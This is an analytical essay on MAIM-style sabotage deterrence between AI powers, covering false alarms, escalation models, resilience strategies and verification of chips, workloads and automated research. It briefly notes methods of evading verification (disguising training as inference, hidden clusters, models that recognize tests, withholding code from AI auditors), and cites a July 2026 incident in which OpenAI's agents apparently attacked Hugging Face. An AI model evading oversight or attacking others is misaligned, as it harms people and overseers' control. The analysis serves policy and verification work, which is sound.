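One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. According to a study they quote, he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. Lake argues on The Duck of Minerva that Saddam had several audiences in mind, including Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority.

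Other motives could have produced similar behavior. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes an Iraqi leadership that had trouble controlling its subordinates and was unlikely to get sanctions lifted whether it revealed more about its weapons or kept denying everything. Saddam may have obstructed inspectors partly to protect the security services that kept him in power. A foreign government could similarly mistake an AI company's product secrecy or disorganization for an attempt to hide a bid for superintelligence.

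Saddam may have gained for a while from the uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. Iran did not invade, although nobody can show that the uncertainty was the reason. In the model, the American fear after September 11 that Iraq would arm terrorists corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the second.

By then the doubt was hard to remove. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War*, published in January 2003, reported that inspectors had investigated every site the United States and Britain had named as a potential weapons factory and had found no evidence of weapons production. The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well". The United States invaded that March in response to what proved to be a false alarm.

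It is unclear whether earlier openness would have saved Saddam. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) explains that some scholars think the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, while others think it wanted to preserve American dominance. If dominance was the main aim, Saddam was facing something like the model's hawk, and proof that he had disarmed might not have helped.

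The model doesn't apply directly to MAIM, because the opportunist in the model attacks a weak state, while under MAIM, states threaten a rival that is becoming strong. A country that exaggerated its AI progress might therefore provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state may be vulnerable when it has completed only some of the steps toward a weapon, and fairly safe once it has completed them all, but they leave that problem to future work. An AI project in this position would have reason to understate its progress until it had a system powerful enough to protect it. Its rivals would then have the least information while sabotage could still work.

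The model also complicates the case for openness. Clear information can bring peace in Debs and Monteiro's theory, because a visible weapons program would invite attack, but in this model it can encourage weapons programs, because a state that is visibly weak would be a target. A state that is behind in AI may therefore open its laboratories only if it trusts its rivals not to exploit what they learn.

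### Whether a hardened project is a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its AI project against sabotage while ignoring moderate sabotage and refusing transparency or negotiation, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider stronger measures.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends a strategy of restraint and resilience that includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody can launch a preemptive strike against American AI. An American laboratory that followed his advice could therefore cross a Chinese threshold based on Hendrycks and Khoja's.

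Hardening is weaker evidence of danger when more harmless projects do it. Suppose again that 5 percent of projects are dangerous, and that 90 percent of those harden. If only 10 percent of harmless projects harden, a hardened project has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. If 60 percent do, the chance is 7 percent. The higher rate seems more realistic, because companies have good reasons to protect their models from criminals and terrorists. A public threat of sabotage weakens the evidence further by giving harmless projects another reason to harden.

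A government that had threatened sabotage could easily see a rival's new defenses as preparation for a bid for superintelligence, when the rival was only responding to the threat. Snyder notes Jervis's finding that leaders commonly overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it causes, and underestimate how far it is reacting to their own actions.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other conditions help, since a company worried only about theft has less reason to reject talks. But a government with a harmless project might also refuse to negotiate while someone was sabotaging that project. Iran has refused full monitoring on similar grounds.

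Mazarr's recommendations also differ in how much they hide from foreign observers. A stronger building or a backup power supply makes an attack less effective but leaves the data center visible, whereas hiding or scattering the chips makes observers more likely to miss warning signs. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, which would be harder if China followed the same advice. A state that wanted protection without alarming its rivals could harden all its large data centers to a published standard and conceal none of them. Unusual security at one laboratory would then be a more useful warning.

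### Evidence planted by a third country

A country far behind in AI might benefit if the United States and China sabotaged each other. It could forge messages suggesting that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, or attack the laboratory and leave clues pointing to the United States. Published work on AI deterrence appears not to have studied either possibility. Arnold, for instance, discusses disinformation only by the racing states.

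Evidence implicating a state has been faked before. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. In 2018, hackers disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Outside experts exposed both deceptions, but a government that stole messages from an AI laboratory might never show them to such experts, because it would want to protect its source.

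Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM works without attribution makes this danger worse. If Chinese officials already expected anonymous American sabotage, they would be quick to blame the United States for an attack by someone else.

A third country could plant a message or bribe an informant much more easily than it could fake a large data center on a rival's territory, so requiring physical evidence as well as documents would make it harder to invent a project. A forger could still attach false documents to a real cluster that a company used for ordinary business. Planted evidence would mostly cause false alarms, but officials who had fallen for a forgery might also dismiss a genuine leak.

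## How acting on a threshold could escalate

What happens after a government sabotages a rival's AI project depends largely on the rival. It may not notice the attack. If it does, it has to work out who was responsible and then decide whether to stop the project, rebuild it or retaliate.

### What the target notices

Small disruptions are easy to miss because large training runs are often interrupted. While training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and attributed most to hardware. An attack that looked like an ordinary fault would delay the project without provoking anyone, as Stuxnet did for a time in Iran.

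The target might discover the sabotage months later, perhaps when relations were worse, and would then have to wonder what else the attacker had tampered with. Delaney points out that China could corrupt an American model or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting the model with military work. A false claim would be much easier to carry out, but it could bring the same retaliation as a real attack.

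A target that recognizes an attack may still not know who carried it out. Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that China was responsible, a 25 percent chance that Russia was, and a 15 percent chance that it was criminals or a disgruntled employee. If they retaliate against China, they have a 40 percent chance of punishing the wrong party. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution harder, because it could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication.

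Leaders under pressure to respond may act on a guess, and an attacker that hides its identity can't control who gets the blame.

### How the target might retaliate

The obvious response to an attack is to sabotage the attacker's own AI project. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND doubts that threatening this would be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its project to stop the leader's more advanced one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something beyond AI, perhaps the attacker's economy or armed forces. If the threat failed and the leader carried it out, the conflict would spread beyond AI.

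The United States has hinted that it might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and this could also apply to an attack on AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which used the phrase "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Few people would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a few corrupted training runs. Mueller thinks there must be a level of attack below which nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, but neither side can be certain in advance where that level is. Limited sabotage is tempting because it seems safe, and a government could easily misjudge how much it can safely carry out.

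Wildeford and Delaney mainly argue that threats of retaliation may deter the sabotage. That would avoid a war over it, but MAIM would not restrain anyone either. For MAIM to work, rivals must fear escalation enough to stop racing, but not so much that they would never carry out sabotage.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about avoiding the largest wars, whose costs are obvious to everyone. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. On this view, escalation after sabotage would take a series of decisions, and leaders could stop at any of them. But he warns that small conflicts can grow, and he advises governments not to secretly attack a serious rival unless they are prepared to be found out.

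States may also attack AI facilities during a war that is not about AI. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. If China struck American data centers during a war over Taiwan, Washington would have trouble telling whether China was enforcing a limit on AI or trying to win the war, and pausing AI research might not stop the attacks.

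### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether two countries with little reason to fight could frighten each other into a war in the same way.

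A simplified model, which is not Schelling's own, shows how the fear can build up. Let *a* be the chance that a government attacks for reasons unrelated to fear of being attacked first. Suppose that each percentage point of risk it sees from its rival adds *b* points to its own chance of attacking. If the two governments are alike and judge each other correctly, each attacks with probability

*p* = *a* + *bp*, so *p* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

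The table sets *a* at 5 percent.

| How strongly each side reacts to the other (*b*) | Chance that each side attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The value of *b* depends mainly on how much a government gains by striking first. In the 1950s, a surprise attack could have destroyed many of the enemy's bombers on the ground, so each side had a strong reason not to wait. Missile submarines later weakened that reason, because the victim could be sure of hitting back.

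Sabotaging an AI project gives a smaller advantage of this kind. Disabling an American data center wouldn't disable American missiles or hackers, so attacking first would give China little protection from retaliation. MAIM should therefore be less prone to this spiral than the early nuclear standoff was.

But some conditions would make escalation more likely. A government that has secretly gained access to a rival's systems could lose that access whenever the rival fixes a flaw, so in a crisis it may prefer to use the access while it can. And as AI takes over more cyber operations, an attack on a rival's computing power would increasingly weaken the rival's ability to respond.

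Preparations for sabotage can also look like preparations for war. If American investigators found Chinese hackers in the systems that power a large data center, they could not easily tell whether Beijing wanted to be able to stop an intelligence recursion or to begin a general attack, because the hackers' access would be the same in either case.

### RAND's warning of a hair-trigger balance

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr published their critique of MAIM in March 2025, within days of the proposal. Mazarr has since restated its main points. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He writes that each would watch the other's progress "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result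 could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The argument about hundreds of targets is weaker. It applies to destroying a country's whole AI industry, but a saboteur might need to disrupt only the few clusters that can support a leading project, perhaps without a physical attack.

A more serious problem is that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could probably prevent the attack. Mazarr describes this as a kind of veto over the rival's threat. Under MAIM, the first-mover advantage may therefore come from reaching superintelligence first. A leading state that suspected an attack was coming would have a reason to speed up development, and its rival would then have a reason to attack sooner.

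In terms of the simplified model, Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics who fear escalation by arguing that *b* is already high without MAIM. The RAND critics think a standing promise of sabotage would raise it further. No direct evidence settles this, because no two countries have openly been in such a standoff. The critics are probably right about a period in which governments had made threats but not yet agreed on what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case if the threats lead fairly quickly to talks and inspections.

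### Whether sabotage delays or denies

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a rival's AI project rather than stop it, because developers can restore damaged models from copies. A determined government might accept each attack as a setback and keep racing, so deterring it would also require a threat of punishment.

Repeated delays can amount to denial, but each attack could start a war. Suppose a project needs 12 more months of work, and each attack stops all work for two months and has an independent 3 percent chance of starting a war.

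| Interval between attacks | Time to finish the project | Number of attacks | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 3 | 9% |
| 4 months | 24 months | 6 | 17% |
| 3 months | 36 months | 12 | 31% |
| 2 months | Never | 18 in the first three years | 42% |

The numbers are invented, and a real saboteur would struggle to keep up such a pace because the target would learn from each attack and block the method. But Abecassis's objection would hold even if every attack worked, because the sabotage would have to continue for as long as the rival wanted to race.

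Two of Hendrycks and Khoja's earlier points could serve as answers. Cutting off the supply of advanced chips might cause a much longer delay than the table's figures. And if MAIM has to last only until states can verify each other's conduct, a delay of a few years could be enough. This is persuasive if negotiations are making progress, but otherwise the saboteur has to keep attacking or move up the escalation ladder.

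Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear retaliation deters because it is almost certain to devastate the enemy, whereas nobody knows how well attacks on an AI project would work. A government that doubts its sabotage would succeed may not dare to threaten it, and a rival that shares those doubts may not be deterred. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens and conceals its AI projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. But if China had also publicly committed to sabotage, both governments would find it politically hard to back down.

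Stealing the leader's model would be less likely to start a war than destroying a data center. A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would leave two governments with a dangerous model instead of one, which would make matters worse if the main danger is losing control of it.

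### The chance that neither side gives way

Delaney's three estimates (70, 60 and 60 percent) imply a 25 percent chance that all three steps of the MAIM argument hold. They also imply the chances of the other outcomes, which bear on escalation.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
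| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

The last outcome is probably the most dangerous, though it doesn't have to mean war. The United States might simply continue the project in better-protected facilities. But China would then have carried out its threat without stopping the project, and would have to choose between accepting it and attacking harder. The second row could also include failed attacks that provoked retaliation.

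Delaney multiplies the estimates as though they were largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. If Chinese leaders predicted that response accurately, most attacks would happen when Washington was ready to back down, and the 17 percent estimate would be too high. But they might misjudge it. Delaney also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing until it attacked.

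Delaney gives two reasons to expect that the United States would back down. American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI, and China would probably accept limits on its own program in return. But giving in to sabotage could look weak. An American president might find it easier to slow down if the government could present this as a safety decision, which gives an attacker another reason to keep quiet about the sabotage. If China instead sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate.

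### Models of mutual sabotage

In the RAND paper on equilibrium strategies, Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival cooperates. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
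|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains one point by choosing sabotage, so both choose it and end up with 1 point each instead of 3. This somewhat supports MAIM's prediction that states will sabotage each other. But the game is a poor model of successful deterrence, in which nobody has to carry out the threat. A threshold also has no role in the game, because each country attacks regardless of what the other does.

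Two players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate, since each can punish a betrayal in a later round. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But Root finds that repeated play makes the AGI race less stable, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. A plausible reason is that the winner might never need the loser's cooperation again. If successful sabotage were worth 20 points instead of 4 because it could decide the race, cooperation would require at least an 89 percent chance of another round. Hidden sabotage would make cooperation harder still, because a country can't punish an attack it hasn't noticed.

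In Root's last version, shared dangers could make cooperation worthwhile. This suggests that two governments worried about the technology itself would be easier to restrain than two governments worried only about each other.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, models a race without sabotage. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, the countries tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

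Neither model is evidence about what real governments will do. A one-round prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual sabotage because of the payoffs the modeler chose. The model by Abraham and colleagues gives both countries the same information, so it can't represent a false alarm. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs would have to change for cooperation to last.

### Games with human players

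In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play governments and companies that compete over several rounds as AI becomes more capable. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that technology firms generally start racing, and that they emphasize safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time.

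The developers drew their conclusions from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, not from a controlled experiment, and "sometimes" gives little idea of how often players chose force. The game was built around a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who have come to explore a dangerous race may be more willing to start one, and they may order attacks more readily because nobody actually dies.

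Such games are better at suggesting what could happen than at estimating how likely it is. Players under pressure choose force without anyone telling them to, and Abecassis has also seen frequent sabotage in exercises between American and Chinese teams. But a real president would hear from generals, allies and lawyers, and would have to live with the result, so the games may exaggerate how readily leaders would attack. They may also understate it, because players don't feel the fear that a real crisis would produce.

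### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes a strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, that does without sabotage thresholds. It begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and, most importantly in his view, make its AI industry and society as a whole harder to disrupt.

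Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a permanent part of relations between rivals. He would instead preserve many ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack without facing retaliation.

The strategy rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance, so its rivals would have little reason to attack to prevent it. Mazarr expects the main danger to come from separate incidents, such as terrorists using AI or systems escaping control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one such incident. He also reads most reports on Chinese officials' views as showing that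 they see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat.

If an intelligence recursion turned a small lead into a large one within months, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change both countries' calculations, and that leaders might act on a belief in sudden dominance even if it was wrong. He thinks resilience and better intelligence gathering would absorb some of the shock. But his strategy offers only persuasion to stop a rival that is about to lose control of a dangerous system. Hendrycks and Khoja would say a state needs the option of sabotage in just this situation.

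### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whichever country gets it first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival gained from AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller draw on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, but they want their approach to work however the transition unfolds, so it depends less on gradual progress than Mazarr's does.

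The decision rule introduced earlier, under which a government should attack only if the probability of danger exceeds *E*/(*sL*), helps explain how Rideout could reduce the pressure for war. With *E* at 20, *s* at 0.5 and *L* at 1,000, a government attacks if that probability exceeds 4 percent. Suppose both countries start at this threshold and only the United States adopts Rideout. If greater American resilience halves the chance that Chinese sabotage succeeds, China's threshold rises to 8 percent. If better defenses halve what the United States would lose to a Chinese AGI, the American threshold also rises to 8 percent. If China also adopted Rideout, with the same effects, both thresholds would rise to 16 percent.

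China might see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance, and weapons built to counter Chinese AI could also be useful in an attack. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that most protective measures are not very threatening, since a backup data center can't be used to invade another country. That is true, but a rival may worry more about the AI work done in the data center than about the building.

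Someone would also have to pay for the extra protection. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist sacrificing efficiency unless they are convinced they need to. The more valuable it seems to reach AGI first, the less willing they will be to accept delays to improve resilience.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not try to change the speed of AI development, so it would not prevent a company in either country from building a system it couldn't control. Better defenses might limit the damage if the system was not too powerful. For someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger, better defenses are a poor substitute for stopping the project. Their remaining alternative to sabotage is an agreement that each side can verify.

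## Inspection and transparency to verify thresholds

Verification differs from espionage because the watched state cooperates. It might declare its data centers, admit inspectors or let a meter record what its chips are doing, and rivals would then depend less on stolen messages. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to open up in this way.

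### Whether threats can win inspections

Abecassis of MIRI considers this plan circular, because a state would need inspections to enforce the threat meant to secure them. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to act if a laboratory turns inspectors away, which a foreign government can see more easily than whether the laboratory has automated its research. A threat can sometimes secure inspections before anyone is able to monitor the threshold itself. In November 2002, Iraq readmitted UN inspectors under threat of invasion, when the United States could not tell whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

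But Iraq was weak and isolated, while China or the United States could answer such a demand with a threat of its own. Inspections also did little to protect Iraq from Israel in 1981 or from the United States in 2003. A government that expects an attack whatever the inspectors find has little reason to let them in.

Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this circularity by starting deterrence with espionage and moving toward verification, so that each step needs only the information from the one before. For instance, spies might locate a large data center. Their government could then press for a visit, and what the inspectors learned would support a more precise threshold.

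The plan depends on the checks working once states accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because a treaty without verification mechanisms would be "toothless". The later stages of MAIM would need many of the same mechanisms, because even when violations can be punished by force, someone has to show that a violation happened.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

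*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declarations of how AI chips are used are accurate and that those uses comply with the rules. They also have to check that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

The simplest measure is a list in which each state declares its data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors can compare the list with sales records and satellite images, since it isn't proof by itself. It reveals the location and size of each site, which rivals may partly know already. Making a list requires no new technology, so states could start exchanging them as soon as they agreed to.

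Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden sites are the weak point in verification. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but whose catalog of large data centers covered only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for. One percent of a million chips, or 10,000, could complete a training run prohibited by MIRI's draft agreement in little more than a day if they were H100s.

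Satellites find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling units that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten were assuming that nobody was trying to hide the site, and they think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if someone was.

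Electricity records are less useful for finding small data centers than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

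### Locating chips by signal delay

After a state declares its chips, rivals may want to check that the chips haven't moved. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip could delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't make itself seem closer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers narrow down the location.

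Such a check reveals little except a chip's rough location. It can confirm that the chip is still in the right region but not what it is doing, and it is useless for unregistered chips.

Location verification is probably the technical measure closest to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add it to advanced chips through a firmware update. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported American chips. The bill had not become law by November, when *5G CATS* (2026) described timing-based location checks as the state of the art. Nvidia already offers customers an optional service that reports whether a chip is in its authorized region, but someone else has to act on the report.

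The American bill is meant to catch smugglers. Under a deal between rivals, China would have to accept chips that report to servers the United States trusts, and Chinese manufacturers would have to build the same feature into their own chips.

### Inspectors on site

An inspector in the building can count the chips, confirm that some are switched off and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. But visits also reveal more than other verification methods do, because even an honest inspector would learn how the building is laid out, how it is guarded and what equipment it depends on.

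On-site inspection is well established in other fields. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No state has ever used this right. No international body has comparable powers over AI.

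*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes requiring the owner to switch the chips off when inspectors can't rule out prohibited training. Inspectors could easily confirm that the chips stayed off, but a shutdown could interrupt valuable or even critical services, so the paper looks for ways to let permitted work continue.

### Confirming what a cluster is computing

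Training and inference use power in different ways. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and used the measurements to train a detector. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the detector on each disguise after preparing it with the other three, so that the disguise was unfamiliar. It still caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises.

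These results are encouraging, but a data center runs thousands of chips on several jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole data centers, but with simulated power readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements from only one type of H200. Nobody appears to have published a test on a full-size cluster whose owner was trying to cheat.

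An imperfect detector would be more useful to inspectors than to a saboteur. If it wrongly flagged a cluster that was serving customers, inspectors could ask for more evidence, and the owner might lose a few hours of work.

Inspectors could also check that the declared jobs account for all the available chip time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours. If the owner's declared jobs used 650,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 70,000. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those hours could provide about 2.5×10²³ FLOP, which is below their limit on new training runs but more than twice their limit on further training of an existing model.

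Inspectors could rerun part of a job and compare the results to confirm that it was what the owner claimed. This gives stronger evidence than a power reading, but it requires the owner's code and data. Baker and colleagues propose keeping these in a small cluster that both sides have physically secured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, which inspectors would still have to interpret.

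Most of this technology isn't ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including chips that meter their own computation, were still in research and development. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build several independent layers of verification. Until the technology improves substantially, though, they expect a determined state could get around the layers that rely on chips and sensors.

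### Inspectors that report only a verdict

Researchers have begun to build parts of the AI inspectors that the MAIM proposal treats as speculative. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read. The auditor examines private files and produces a signed answer without releasing the files. The paper's main example is checking the software behind scientific articles, a much less adversarial setting than an inspection between rival powers.

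*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses similar enclaves to run safety tests on AI models. The developer doesn't have to hand over the model, and the enclave signs the results so that others can check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that early pilots of confidential testing used models that were not in commercial use.

An AI reviewer's verdict depends on the files it receives. A laboratory could submit the code for its permitted projects and withhold the code for a prohibited one, so inspectors would still have to account for all its chips. Scher adds that outsiders would need proof that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Two rivals would also have to agree on which model to trust, since an American model inspecting a Chinese laboratory would worry Beijing for the same reasons that an American inspector would.

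If secrecy limits what a government receives to the word "noncompliant," the government can't show other countries why it is considering sabotage, and the accused laboratory can't rebut the finding.

### Automated research in a permitted facility

The table matches these measures to the main thresholds in AI deterrence proposals.

| Threshold | Most useful checks | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
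| A very large cluster of chips | Declarations, satellite images, location checks, inspectors | Whether other clusters are hidden |
| A large training run | Power readings, accounting for chip time, reruns | Training on hidden or scattered chips |
| A dangerous capability | Confidential tests | Models that the developer withholds, or that recognize a test |
| Self-improvement without human approval | Resident auditors, experiment records | Whether the approval is a formality |
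| Fully autonomous research | Review of what models are doing, auditors, whistleblowers | How much people still contribute |

The last row is MAIM's main red line, which the physical measures do little to verify. An AI system mostly runs inference whether it is designing experiments or answering customers' questions, so power readings would not distinguish the two. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips, their location and the absence of a large training run, and still miss the start of a recursion.

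Inspectors would have to look at what the models were writing. Scher suggests automated classifiers that read the instructions given to AI systems and the results, and flag prohibited research. Many companies already screen how their models are used, though for other purposes. But it would be difficult to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything, and users could disguise their work.

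Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, but it assumes a ban on certain kinds of research. Under such a ban, an auditor can sometimes point to code that shouldn't exist. MAIM allows AI-assisted research, so the same code could be acceptable if people directed the work and a violation if they didn't. The auditor would have to judge how much their direction mattered, which METR found hard even with a company's help.

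Some of the research could also take place elsewhere. Scher cites a finding that about half the new algorithms behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Researchers would eventually need a large cluster to prove that an idea worked at full scale, and inspectors could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. That could catch a secret project, but only once it tried to use its discoveries.

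People may be the best source of information about a hidden recursion. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. He suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But a laboratory needs fewer researchers as it automates, so by the time it started a recursion, there might be few people left who could report it.

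### How much openness is safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being watched. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement even if both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

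The earlier decision rule, under which a government attacks if the probability of danger exceeds *E*/(*sL*), shows how an inspection could backfire. With *E* at 20, *s* at 0.5 and *L* at 1,000, the threshold is 4 percent, so a government that puts the danger at 3.5 percent waits. Suppose its inspectors visit the rival's data center and find nothing alarming, and it lowers its estimate to 3 percent. But they also see how the cooling and backup power work, which raises *s*, the chance that sabotage succeeds, to 0.8. The threshold falls to 2.5 percent, below the new estimate, and the government attacks even though it considers the project less dangerous than before. If the inspectors had learned only whether the site complied, *s* would have stayed at 0.5 and the government would have kept waiting.

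Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also warns that openness about AI development can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Openness adds less danger if spies have already found the weak points. This seems to be roughly true of American laboratories, so inspections there might add less risk than it seems.

In another chapter, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors verifying limits on an advanced AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the owner uses it, which no major power would want to share.

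Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect technology to let inspectors check a model without seeing it. The two positions are partly about different things, since Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on military uses of AI, which are largely software. Large clusters have visible infrastructure, as nuclear programs do, and inspectors can count chips without reading any code. The dead zone is a more serious problem for a threshold based on automated research, because inspectors would need to see the work itself.

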